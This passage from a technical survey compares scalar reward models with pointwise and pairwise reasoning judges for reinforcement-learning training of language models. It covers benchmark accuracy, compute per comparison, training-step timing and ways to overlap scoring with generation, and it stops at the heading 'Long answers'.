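Song and colleagues train a pointwise judge on preference pairs instead, as developers do with scalar models. For each pair in the data, the judge writes four assessments of the answer that people chose and four of the one they rejected, with only one answer in view each time. Every assessment ends in a score from 0 to 10. Let $\bar{s}^{\,c}$ and $\bar{s}^{\,r}$ be the mean scores of the chosen and the rejected answer. An assessment of the chosen answer with score $s_i^c$, or of the rejected answer with score $s_i^r$, then earns

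$$r_i^c = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_i^c > \bar{s}^{\,r} + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad r_i^r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_i^r < \bar{s}^{\,c} - \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The margin $\delta$ is 0 when the annotators called the chosen answer "better" and 1 when they called it "much better". Suppose $\delta$ is 0, the chosen answer gets scores of 7, 8, 6 and 7, and the rejected one gets 6, 5, 8 and 5. The means are 7 and 6, so the 6 for the chosen answer and the 8 for the rejected one earn −1, and all the other scores earn +1. GRPO then makes the reasoning that led to the two scores that earned −1 less likely.

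Song and colleagues also tried using the Bradley-Terry sigmoid of the score difference as the reward, and training collapsed. Pushing the scores further apart always raised that reward, even when their order was already right.

To find out what the judge loses by never seeing both answers, they trained three models from the same 32-billion-parameter base on the same 21,000 pairs:

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
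|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Pairwise reasoning judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| Pointwise reasoning judge | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

The two reasoning judges have similar averages, but the pointwise judge scores 4.7 points lower than the pairwise judge on RM-Bench and 3.5 points higher on JudgeBench. The pairwise judge probably does better on RM-Bench because its input contains both answers. The pointwise judge's lead on JudgeBench is about 12 of the 350 pairs, so it could be partly luck. In a separate test of 8-billion-parameter judges trained with equal numbers of sampled judgments, the pairwise version led by 0.9 to 1.9 points on the average of the two benchmarks.

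Pointwise scores also produce ties. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2 percent of benchmark pairs. Averaging two scores per answer reduced ties to 2.3 percent and raised accuracy over four benchmarks from 77.2 to 79.6 percent. In the worked example, scoring each answer twice would take 3.7 million written tokens, still about a quarter of the number needed to compare every pair.

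Song and colleagues then used the judges to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. Their pointwise judge made 8 assessments per prompt, while the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* made 32 comparisons. The policy trained with the pointwise judge scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, reaching 54.0 percent, up from 47.9 before training. The pointwise judge needed four votes per answer to beat the pairwise judge from *RM-R1*. With four votes, it used about as much compute as that judge and raised the policy's score to 56.6 percent.

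They also timed the scoring on eight AMD MI300X GPUs. Each step took 133 seconds with a scalar model, 210 with the pointwise judge and 560 with the judge from *RM-R1*, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. The scalar figure looks too high. Even if all 64 prompts had eight answers of the maximum length, 8,192 tokens, the arithmetic would take less than 30 seconds at the GPUs' peak speed. Overhead probably accounts for much of the rest, in which case the ratio of 1.6 between the pointwise judge and the scalar model understates the real gap. The comparison between the two reasoning judges is more informative. The pointwise judge took 22 hours longer to train than the *RM-R1* judge but shortened the policy's training from 108 hours to 47, so it saved more time than it added within one run.

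Part of a pointwise assessment depends only on the prompt, so the judge can write that part once and reuse it for every answer. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter judge that first writes a list of criteria from the prompt alone, then applies it to each answer. If criteria made up 300 of the 900 tokens in each assessment in the worked example, writing them once per prompt would cut the judge's output from 1.8 million tokens to 1.3 million.

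Shared criteria also seem to make the scores more comparable. In a preliminary test by Hu and colleagues, a large general-purpose model judged better with shared criteria than with criteria written separately for each answer, and the gain was larger on benchmarks with more answers per prompt. It was 0.3 points on RewardBench (two answers), 1.0 on its successor RewardBench 2 (four), and 1.5 on RM-Bench (six). The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the trend is only suggestive.

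With a pointwise judge, developers can use extra judgments to score more answers or to score each answer several times. Hu and colleagues tried both with an 8-billion-parameter policy and tested it on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, where another language model judges the answers. With groups of 4 answers and one score per answer, the policy reached 16.3. Averaging four scores per answer raised this to 17.6, and groups of 8 with one score each raised it to 18.2. The difference between the last two results is within the margin of error. The larger groups needed half as many judgments as the repeated scoring but twice as many answers from the policy.

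## Where reward scoring slows the training loop

Reward scoring slows training when the rest of the hardware has to wait for it. With a scalar reward model, training mostly waits for the policy to generate its answers. A reasoning reward model also generates text to judge those answers, which can take longer than generating them. Developers can avoid much of this delay by running both steps at once, but the reasoning reward model still needs GPUs.

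### The timeline of a step

In a synchronous training step, generation, scoring and the update run one after another, so their times add up:

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{score}} + T_{\text{update}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough timings for a policy with 70 billion parameters on 64 GPUs. Generation takes 30 to 45 seconds, and the update takes 8 to 12. Another 4 to 6 seconds go to computing each answer's probability under the original model, which helps keep the policy from drifting too far from that model. Scoring with a scalar model takes 5 to 8 seconds, about a tenth of the total.

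Measurements also show that generation usually takes the most time. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took more than 68.4 percent of the time in RLHF runs. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 percent for a code model and 91 percent for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95 percent with a limit of 32,000 or more. Where a simple program can check the answer, scoring takes almost no time. In the first stage of training for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), all the reward computation for 150 steps took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds. Generation took only 37 percent of that stage for the smaller model and 23 percent for the larger one, but 81 and 87 percent of the later stage, which used far more compute.

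Much of the generation time is spent waiting for a few long answers. In a collection of one million chatbot conversations, Wang, Yang and colleagues found a median answer length of 378 tokens and a 95th percentile of 1,373. As the short answers finish, the batch shrinks and the GPU decodes less efficiently. At one point in their runs, one instance of the policy was generating 24 answers at 1,453 tokens per second, while another was generating its one remaining answer at 103. They calculate that moving five answers to the second instance would have raised the combined speed by 40 percent. In the later stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, the larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time.

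### What faster scalar scoring saves

Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026), in *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, timed several ways of running the same scalar model. They tested two small reward models on a laptop with a 6-gigabyte GPU, restarting the program for each repetition because single runs varied too much. On the GPU, PyTorch, the usual software for such models, took a median of 57 milliseconds per answer in its default mode, their own C++ engine took 27, and PyTorch's compiler, which merges small operations into larger ones, took 19.

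How answers were batched affected speed more than the choice of software. The engine scored 40 answers per second one at a time, but only 10 per second in batches of eight when every answer was padded to one fixed length. Grouping answers of similar length raised the batched rate to 54. Running a separate copy of the model for each request didn't help, and eight copies exceeded the GPU's memory.

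Pulipaka and colleagues argue that these gains mainly free resources and don't shorten the training step much. They didn't test this in a training run, but an earlier measurement they cite supports it. In that measurement, generation took over 85 percent of the step and the update took about 10 percent, which leaves at most 5 percent for scoring and everything else. If scoring took all of that 5 percent, cutting it from 57 to 19 milliseconds would shorten the step by 3.3 percent.

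Faster scoring can still save useful GPU time in a long run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) counts about 400 million scoring passes for 100,000 steps with 512 prompts and 8 answers each. At 800 tokens per pass, a 7-billion-parameter model would keep one H100 busy for 54 days at peak speed. Doubling the scoring speed would save 27 GPU-days, or about ten hours of a very long run on 64 GPUs.

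A scalar reward model can become a bottleneck if the training method calls it often. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) alters the sentences of an answer and scores the altered versions to estimate how much each sentence contributed to the reward. These extra passes are the method's main computational bottleneck, even though the scalar model is smaller than the policy (2 billion parameters versus 9 billion).

### When the scorer also writes

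With a reasoning judge, the scoring phase also involves generating text, and the update has to wait for the longest judgment. At the peak speeds used earlier, an 8-billion-parameter judge on an otherwise idle H100 takes 4.3 seconds to write 900 tokens. A judgment of 8,192 tokens, the limit Chen and colleagues set when training their judge, takes 39 seconds. If only one in a thousand judgments reaches that limit, a step with 2,048 judgments still has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one.

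Few papers report step times for training with a language-model grader, and some of those that do combine grading time with other work. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the clearest breakdown. It trains a policy using a language-model grader that checks each answer against several criteria. Grading takes about 60 seconds per step, generation 40 and the update 15, so grading takes just over half of the step. Switching to a mixture-of-experts grader with 3 billion active parameters cut grading time to 18 seconds, a quarter of the shorter step, and the policy's score on a medical benchmark fell slightly.

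In *CogEvol* (2026), a policy writes web pages and a separate server scores 64 of them per step. Scoring takes about 55 seconds with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 81 seconds with a 27-billion-parameter one, both within the 120 seconds allowed per step. The slowest 1 percent of requests take 76 to 82 seconds. According to the paper, these don't block training because the loop waits for the whole batch, but waiting for the whole batch includes waiting for the slowest request.

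*StageBreaker* (2026) measured training time in reinforcement learning for video generators, where the judge processes many frames, writes its reasoning, and repeats both whenever it requests more frames. Scoring and the update together took 63 to 75 percent of each training step. Part of that time comes from the update, which is also unusually slow for video generators. For text, the scoring times from Song and colleagues are among the few direct comparisons between reasoning judges and a scalar model.

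Judging each of an agent's actions, rather than its final result, multiplies the number of calls to the reward model. *PAIR* (2026) estimates that 500 training steps with 32 prompts and 8 attempts each would need about 770,000 judgments and 107 GPU-hours of judging. Each judgment would take only about half a GPU-second, but each training step would need about 770 GPU-seconds of judging.

### Separate and shared GPUs

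The simplest remedy is to run the judge on its own GPUs behind a server, as in *CogEvol*. The judge can then use software built for fast decoding, and its weights stay in memory. In a synchronous loop, though, each set of GPUs is idle while the other works. If a step took 40 seconds for generation, 60 for grading and 15 for updating, the judge's GPUs would be idle for 48 percent of the step and the policy's GPUs for 52 percent.

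Sharing GPUs avoids this idle time but uses more memory. Two 8-billion-parameter models in 16-bit format occupy 32 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves 48 for key-value caches instead of the 64 available with one model, so each batch holds a quarter fewer judgments. The training update needs further memory. Developers can instead load each model only when its phase begins, but moving weights takes time. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, restarting the generation software and sending it the updated weights added noticeable overhead even without a judge.

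Small experiments can run the policy's generation, its training and the judge's server on a single GPU, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) did with a 96-gigabyte GPU. A run of 300 steps, with 256 answers per step, took 4.8 hours on average, or 58 seconds per step. Answer length had a large effect on the time, which fell to 2.7 hours in runs where one pattern took over the policy's answers and made them shorter.

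### Scoring while the policy writes

A judge can start on each answer as soon as the policy finishes it, so most of the judging happens while the policy is still generating the longest answers in the batch. This works well for pointwise judging, but a pairwise judge has to wait until both answers exist, so comparisons that involve the longest answer can't start until the end. The judge also processes smaller batches when answers arrive a few at a time, so it uses its GPUs less efficiently.

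For agents, the judge can begin even earlier, during the task itself. The policy in *SeekJudge* (2026) operates a computer through screenshots and actions, and its GPUs are idle while the computer carries out each action. The training system sends each screenshot and action to the judge's server immediately. The server puts them in order and runs the first two stages of the judgment before the task ends, which makes the server more complicated but means that only the last stage adds to the waiting time.

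Asynchronous training goes further and starts the next batch of answers while the judge is still working on the current one. Chen and colleagues make this argument in an appendix on the overhead of *RM-R1*. If generation takes $T_1$ and judging takes $T_2$, then the total wait falls from the sum to the maximum:

$$T_1 + T_2 \;\longrightarrow\; \max(T_1, T_2)$$

They add that the two times are often similar for complex tasks, so the practical overhead of a reasoning judge can be minimal. They give no timings, but based on the figures in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, perfect overlap would shorten the step from 115 seconds to 75, because the 40 seconds of generation would run during the 60 seconds of grading. With the lighter grader, the step would drop from 73 seconds to 55, and grading would add no time.

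A judge that adds no time to training can still be expensive. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are equal and the judge has as many GPUs as the policy, overlapping removes the delay, but the developer pays for twice as many GPUs as the policy alone would use.

The other cost is stale data. The policy writes the next batch before it has learned from the current one, so by the time of the update, the answers come from a slightly older version. GRPO has a partial correction for this. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one:

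$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})}$$

It also clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage has already become 30 percent more probable, it no longer contributes to the update. Clipping keeps old data from causing very large updates, but it also wastes more of the data as the two versions of the policy diverge. A delay of one step is probably harmless in most runs, although Chen and colleagues don't test this.

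### Making each token cheaper

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, production systems commonly use 8-bit reward models for scoring. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the time to fetch the weights, so the 8-billion-parameter judge's minimum time per token falls from 4.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The change also frees 8 gigabytes of memory, enough for the caches of about 24 more judgments.

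The drawback of 8-bit precision is rounding error. Pulipaka and colleagues found that even at 32-bit precision, adding numbers in a different order on the GPU changed scores by up to 0.004, and 8-bit rounding is much coarser. Rounding error matters most when answers have nearly equal scores, like the two about Schrödinger's cat that differed by 0.01. In a reasoning judge, a small error can change one token and then everything the judge writes after it. A developer would have to measure how often that changes the verdict.

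In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens it accepts, and the method doesn't change the distribution of its outputs. Wang, Yang and colleagues write the gain as

$$\text{speedup}(n) = \frac{a(n)\, t_{\text{normal}}}{t_{\text{spec}}(n)}$$

where $n$ is the number of drafted tokens sent for checking, $a(n)$ the number accepted, $t_{\text{normal}}$ the time for one ordinary decoding step, and $t_{\text{spec}}(n)$ the time for drafting and checking. If drafting and checking take 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step and the model accepts three tokens, decoding runs twice as fast.

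The method uses otherwise idle arithmetic capacity and wastes the work done on rejected tokens, so it helps most when few texts remain in the batch. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that sending 24 drafted tokens for checking worked well late in the generation phase but gave less speedup early on, when the GPU was already busy. Their system predicts $a(n)$ and $t_{\text{spec}}(n)$ at every step and picks the best $n$. They built it for the policy, but a judge could use the same method and may suit it better, because the judge's weights stay fixed during a run and its draft model doesn't become outdated as the policy's can.

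### When judging sets the pace

With a fixed number of GPUs, overlapping the phases only fills idle time. If the work divided perfectly among $N$ GPUs, the shortest possible step would be the total work in GPU-seconds divided by $N$, whatever the schedule. To tell whether judging can finish within the time generation takes, we therefore need to compare the judge's share of the work with its share of the GPUs.

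The table does this for the earlier example of 128 prompts with 16 answers each, using 8-billion-parameter models on H100s at peak speed. In one case, the policy writes only a 600-token answer. In the other, it first writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, which the judge doesn't read. The update takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, three times as many as a forward pass.

| Work per step (GPU-seconds) | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer |
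|---|---|---|
| Generation | 34 | 2,760 |
| Update | 79 | 675 |
| Scalar reward model | 27 | 27 |
| Reasoning judge, circular comparisons | 246 | 246 |
| Reasoning judge, all pairs | 1,850 | 1,850 |

When the policy writes only short answers, judging takes 69 percent of the total work under the circular scheme and 94 percent when the judge compares all pairs. If the judge had a quarter of the GPUs, the policy would have to wait for it under both schemes. When the policy reasons at length, judging takes only 7 percent of the work under the circular scheme, which a quarter of the GPUs could easily handle. Comparing all pairs would take 35 percent, so the policy would still have to wait.

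Chen and colleagues' argument therefore works best for policies that write much more than their judges. Reasoning judges could add relatively less compute as policies reason for longer, provided that the judge doesn't read the reasoning. Real shares will differ from these, because long answers and long judgments both leave GPUs partly idle. For example, the scalar model's share is 19 percent in the first case but a tenth in the 70-billion-parameter example, where generation ran much less efficiently.

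### A deployment with eight judges

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined several of these remedies. They ran eight copies of a judge on eight GPUs and queried them asynchronously, so that judging overlapped with the policy's updates. The policy and the judge both had 8 billion parameters, and the policy reasoned before answering. Using groups of eight answers, they compared a scalar model with three ways of using the judge. The first rewards each answer by the probability that it beats a reference answer. The second compares all pairs within the group, and the third compares each answer with eight fixed "anchor" answers that another model wrote in advance.

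| Reward | Judgments per prompt | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | none (8 scores) | 8.2 |
| Probability against one reference | 8 | 10.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 13.2 |
| All pairs, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 10.6 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 |

Even the slowest method took less than twice as long as the scalar model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also report an overhead of 0.5 milliseconds per batch for all pairs, against 0.2 for the scalar model, but this covers only calculating rankings from finished verdicts. Fetching the judge's weights for a single token would take longer than 0.5 milliseconds.

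Training time didn't grow in proportion to the number of judgments. The first 28 judgments per prompt added 5 hours to the scalar model's training time, and another 196 for voting added 2 more. One likely reason is that the GPUs had spare capacity to run votes in parallel, so most of the delay may have come from waiting for judgments to finish rather than from the amount of text.

Anchors were faster than all pairs despite needing more than twice as many judgments. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that the anchors exist before training starts, so the judge can begin as soon as the policy finishes any one answer. For a group of eight, anchors need fewer comparisons than all pairs only if there are three or fewer anchors, although the paper presents them as the scheme with fewer comparisons. Writing the anchors took about an hour on 16 GPUs. Training took about nine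 hours, less than an hour longer than with the scalar model.

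## Accuracy of scalar models and reasoning judges at equal size and equal compute

A judge that reasons uses more compute than the same judge with a one-token verdict and scores about five to seven points higher, averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Some of that gain comes from training rather than from the reasoning. With enough preference data, a scalar model comes within a point of a reasoning judge of the same size while using about 40 percent fewer FLOPs per comparison.

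### The same weights with and without reasoning

The cleanest comparisons use the same weights with and without reasoning. Wu and colleagues trained their F/S-RM judges from the open Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge normally names A or B in its first token, but if the word "tie" follows the prompt, it reasons first. Zhu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge, CAMEL, gives one verdict before its reasoning and one after. Both systems are designed to reason only on some comparisons, but the teams also tested them with reasoning always off and always on.

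| Judge | Verdict | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM 4B | One token | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| F/S-RM 4B | Reasoning | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| F/S-RM 8B | One token | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| F/S-RM 8B | Reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| CAMEL 14B | One token | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| CAMEL 14B | Reasoning | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

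All three judges gain more from reasoning on RM-Bench (6.9 to 9.4 points) than on RewardBench (2.3 to 4.6). One reason is that RewardBench leaves less room for improvement. Reasoning removes 35 percent of F/S-RM 8B's one-token errors on RewardBench and 40 percent on RM-Bench, a much smaller difference than the one in points. For CAMEL, the shares are 24 and 37 percent.

Reasoning also turns some right verdicts into wrong ones. For F/S-RM 8B, it corrected 11.2 percent of all verdicts on RewardBench and introduced errors in 6.7 percent. On RM-Bench it corrected 12.0 percent and introduced errors in 4.2 percent, so the net gain was larger than on RewardBench mostly because reasoning introduced fewer errors. On JudgeBench it corrected 25.7 percent and introduced errors in 18.1 percent. It therefore changed 43.8 percent of the JudgeBench verdicts for a net gain of 7.6 points, and some of those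 changes are probably due to randomness in the sampled reasoning.

The average hides large differences between subjects. These are the results for F/S-RM 8B:

| Section | One token | Reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 75.7 | 89.4 | 13.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 64.9 | 75.8 | 10.9 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 93.1 | 94.5 | 1.4 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 82.7 | 83.9 | 1.2 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 58.6 | 77.6 | 19.0 |
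| JudgeBench, coding | 67.9 | 81.0 | 13.1 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 78.4 | 82.1 | 3.7 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.6 | 61.9 | −0.7 |

Reasoning helps most where the judge can work out the answer, as in a logic puzzle or a program. It doesn't help on the knowledge questions, and the 4-billion-parameter judge lost 5.6 points on them. A judge that doesn't know a fact usually can't derive it by writing more. For a developer whose prompts are mostly ordinary chat, the 1.2-point gain on RM-Bench's chat section may be a better guide than the average gain of 6.6 points.

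### How much of the gain comes from training

These comparisons hold the weights fixed, but the two kinds of verdict were trained differently. CAMEL's reinforcement learning rewards the reasoning and the final verdict but not the first verdict. The one-token scores therefore come from a verdict trained only by supervised fine-tuning on the labels.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with GRPO to give a verdict without reasoning, and doubled the number of samples per example to keep the comparison fair. The table lists each score first without reasoning at test time, then with it.

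| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-14B) | 81.9 → 83.3 | 71.1 → 73.2 | 62.6 → 65.0 | 71.9 → 73.8 |
| Supervised, verdict only | 90.6 → 90.5 | 72.7 → 72.7 | 64.8 → 66.1 | 76.0 → 76.4 |
| GRPO, verdict only | 91.2 → 90.0 | 83.5 → 84.0 | 62.9 → 74.2 | 79.2 → 82.7 |
| CAMEL | 90.5 → 92.8 | 74.8 → 84.2 | 65.2 → 71.6 | 76.8 → 82.9 |

With GRPO, the one-token judge reaches 83.5 percent on RM-Bench, less than a point below CAMEL with reasoning. Almost all of CAMEL's 9.4-point gain on that benchmark is therefore achievable without generating any reasoning. On JudgeBench, however, the one-token judge stays within about two points of 62.9 percent regardless of training, and only reasoning raises it above 70. CAMEL's average advantage shrinks from 6.1 points to 3.7 when the comparison is with the GRPO-trained one-token judge.

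Two of the variants that Zhu and colleagues tested score lower on RewardBench with reasoning, although the paper concludes that reasoning improves every variant on every benchmark. For judges that have had no reinforcement learning, reasoning adds only 0.4 to 1.9 points on average.

Wu and colleagues likewise used GRPO only for the reasoning mode. This changed the one-token verdict's scores by less than a point. But training the one-token F/S-RM with its own reinforcement learning might close part of the gap, as it did for CAMEL.

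Reasoning improved accuracy by a similar amount in two comparisons at 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a base model to give only the answer and another to reason, using the same preference data. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, another preference benchmark, the answer-only version scored 77.4 percent and the reasoning version 81.2. The reasoning version had also learned from judgments written by stronger models, which could explain its lead. To test this, they trained another copy on the same judgments and then trained it to answer directly. It scored 77.8, so the judgments alone don't account for the difference. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, described earlier, a scalar model trailed two reasoning judges by about six points after training on the same pairs.

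Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with reasoning limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and its accuracy rose with the limit.

### What more preference data does for a scalar model

F/S-RM was trained on about 20,000 preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces a collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, and eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues put the models' training data at 20 million pairs. By either count, the scalar models had at least a thousand times as much data as F/S-RM. People checked part of the scalar models' data, and language models working under human guidance labelled the rest, so the labels may reflect some of the judges' ability.

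In tests by Wu and colleagues, the scalar model built on Qwen3-8B averages 83.2 percent, and F/S-RM 8B with reasoning, which has the same base, averages 84.2 percent. The reasoning judge's lead comes entirely from RM-Bench, where it is 5.6 points ahead. The scalar model leads by 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on JudgeBench. At 4 billion parameters, the averages are nearly equal, at 81.4 and 81.5 percent.

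Older scalar models do much worse for their size. Those with 27 to 70 billion parameters average between 77 and 80 percent on the same benchmarks. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, its 1.7-billion-parameter model beats the best earlier 70-billion-parameter scalar model on average over seven benchmarks. It uses about one fortieth of the FLOPs per judgment. This improvement is larger than the effect of any change in the amount of reasoning discussed so far.

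Comparing a new reasoning judge with an old scalar model therefore exaggerates what the reasoning contributes. For example, in RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter scalar model from 2024, gets 44.8 percent of them right. F/S-RM 8B gets 87.4 percent with reasoning and 81.5 percent with a single token, so most of the gap between the two models must come from the base model, the training data, or seeing both answers together.

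### Accuracy per FLOP

Comparing these models with the compute formula requires token counts. Wu and colleagues found that their judge's input averages 599 tokens on RewardBench, 1,006 on RM-Bench and 1,660 on JudgeBench, for a mean of about 1,090. The calculation below assumes the same input length for a scalar model, as in the earlier worked example.

The output length of F/S-RM has to be estimated from its speed. On an A100 GPU, the 8-billion-parameter judge takes 35.5 milliseconds to generate its first reasoning token when the input is already cached. A full judgment takes 21 seconds on RewardBench, 25 on RM-Bench and 32 on JudgeBench. If every token took as long as the first, the judgments would be about 600, 700 and 900 tokens long. For CAMEL, the average output lengths that Zhu and colleagues report with their gate imply about 750, 1,030 and 1,620 tokens per reasoned judgment.

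| Model | Average accuracy | FLOPs per comparison (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 4B, scalar | 81.4 | 9 |
| F/S-RM 4B, one token | 76.9 | 9 |
| F/S-RM 4B, reasoning | 81.5 | 15 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar | 83.2 | 17 |
| F/S-RM 8B, one token | 77.6 | 17 |
| F/S-RM 8B, reasoning | 84.2 | 29 |
| CAMEL 14B, one token | 76.8 | 30 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B, scalar (2024) | 76.9 | 59 |
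| CAMEL 14B, reasoning | 82.9 | 62 |
| INF-ORM 70B, scalar (2024) | 79.7 | 152 |

Within F/S-RM, reasoning is a better use of compute than a larger model. Going from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters doubles the one-token judge's FLOPs and adds 0.7 points, while adding reasoning to the 4-billion-parameter judge takes about 1.7 times the FLOPs and adds 4.6 points. The 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning beats the 8-billion-parameter judge with one token by 3.0 to 4.3 points on all three benchmarks and uses slightly fewer FLOPs. With the longer inputs of the earlier worked example (1,600 tokens read and 900 written), the smaller judge with reasoning uses 20 trillion FLOPs and the larger one-token judge uses 26 trillion.

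This result depends on the length of the reasoning. A judge with half the parameters is cheaper only as long as it writes fewer tokens than it reads:

$$2 \cdot \tfrac{P}{2}\,(T_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}) < 2P\,T_{\text{in}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T_{\text{out}} < T_{\text{in}}$$

At the lengths estimated for CAMEL, the small reasoning judge and the larger one-token judge would use about the same number of FLOPs. F/S-RM's judgments could also be longer than estimated here, because the first token may take longer to generate than the later ones. An A100 needs at least 8 milliseconds to fetch the weights for each token, which puts the upper limit on judgment length at more than four times the estimate. At that limit, the small reasoning judge would use about twice the FLOPs of the larger one-token judge.

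The result is very different when measured by time, with one comparison processed at a time. The small judge takes 21.5 seconds to reason, while the larger one outputs its choice in 0.12 seconds, about 180 times faster.

The scalar models from Skywork-Reward-V2 do better than both. The 4-billion-parameter version matches the small reasoning judge with 60 percent of the FLOPs. F/S-RM 8B with reasoning scores one point higher than the 8-billion-parameter version but uses about 1.7 times as much compute, enough to run a scalar model with 13 billion parameters. The Skywork models gained 1.8 points going from 4 to 8 billion parameters, and if that rate continued, a 13-billion-parameter version would score about 84.5, tying with F/S-RM 8B. This is only an extrapolation, because the series stops at 8 billion.

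These figures leave out training, where the scalar model uses far more data. One pass through 26 million pairs of the benchmarks' average length would take about $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOPs for the 8-billion-parameter model, or about 380 hours on a single H100 at peak speed. Reasoning with F/S-RM 8B would use that much extra compute after about 115 million comparisons, many times what the Nemotron runs described earlier needed. A developer who trains a scalar judge for one run would therefore use more FLOPs on training than they saved by avoiding reasoning. A developer who uses an already released model doesn't need to do this training. The data is harder to reproduce than the training run, since collecting and checking millions of preferences costs more than 380 hours of GPU time.

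### Whether larger models favor reasoning

F/S-RM and CAMEL test reasoning at 4 to 14 billion parameters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares scalar and reasoning models over a wider range of sizes, on seven benchmarks including RewardBench 2. The paper's own judge, RM-NLHF, gets extra reward in training when the main points of its criticism match those a person wrote about the same pair of responses.

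| Model | Type | 7–8B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Scalar | 65.7 | | |
| URM | Scalar | 67.7 | | |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | Scalar | 68.7 | | |
| INF-ORM | Scalar | | | 71.8 |
| RM-R1 | Reasoning | 57.6 | 70.4 | |
| Reward Reasoning Model | Reasoning | 59.0 | 70.1 | |
| RM-NLHF | Reasoning | 63.4 | 73.0 | |

(The paper gives 64.8 as the overall score of the smaller RM-NLHF, but its seven results average 63.4.)

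At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the scalar models score 2 to 11 points higher than the reasoning judges and use less compute. The 70-billion-parameter scalar model is only 3 points better than the best small one, while the reasoning judges gain 10 to 13 points from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models benefit more from size.

A 32-billion-parameter judge uses about as many FLOPs as a 70-billion-parameter scalar model if it writes 1.2 times as many tokens as it reads. The larger models in the table therefore give a rough comparison at equal compute. RM-NLHF scores about a point higher than INF-ORM, and the other two reasoning judges score about a point and a half lower.

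The evidence for the claim about size is thin. Only one scalar model has 70 billion parameters, and it differs from the small ones in training data as well as size. The small reasoning judges also started from an unusually weak base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scores 52.1 percent on these benchmarks before any training as a judge, compared with 66.7 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version. This gap of almost 15 points is larger than the improvement from training in any judge built on either model. F/S-RM 8B, which starts from the newer Qwen3, shows that a small reasoning judge can keep up with scalar models.

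Results from Chen and colleagues support the idea that earlier scalar models gained little from size. InternLM2's scalar model averaged 73.9 percent with 7 billion parameters and 73.6 percent with 20 billion, though the larger model was better on RewardBench and RM-Bench and fell behind only on RMB. The reasoning judges in *RM-R1* scored 73.9 percent with 7 billion parameters, 77.8 percent with 14 billion and 81.2 percent with 32 billion.

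On RewardBench 2 alone, the scalar models still score higher than the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges. The model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25 percent. Wang, Wang and colleagues report 79.1 and 80.0 percent for two 8-billion-parameter scalar models and 80.7 for INF-ORM. The 32-billion-parameter judges get 72.6 to 78.7. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, gets 83.4. A pairwise judge also needs at least three comparisons to choose among four answers. At the lengths in the worked example, a 32-billion-parameter judge would use about nine times the FLOPs of an 8-billion-parameter scalar model.

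### Long answers

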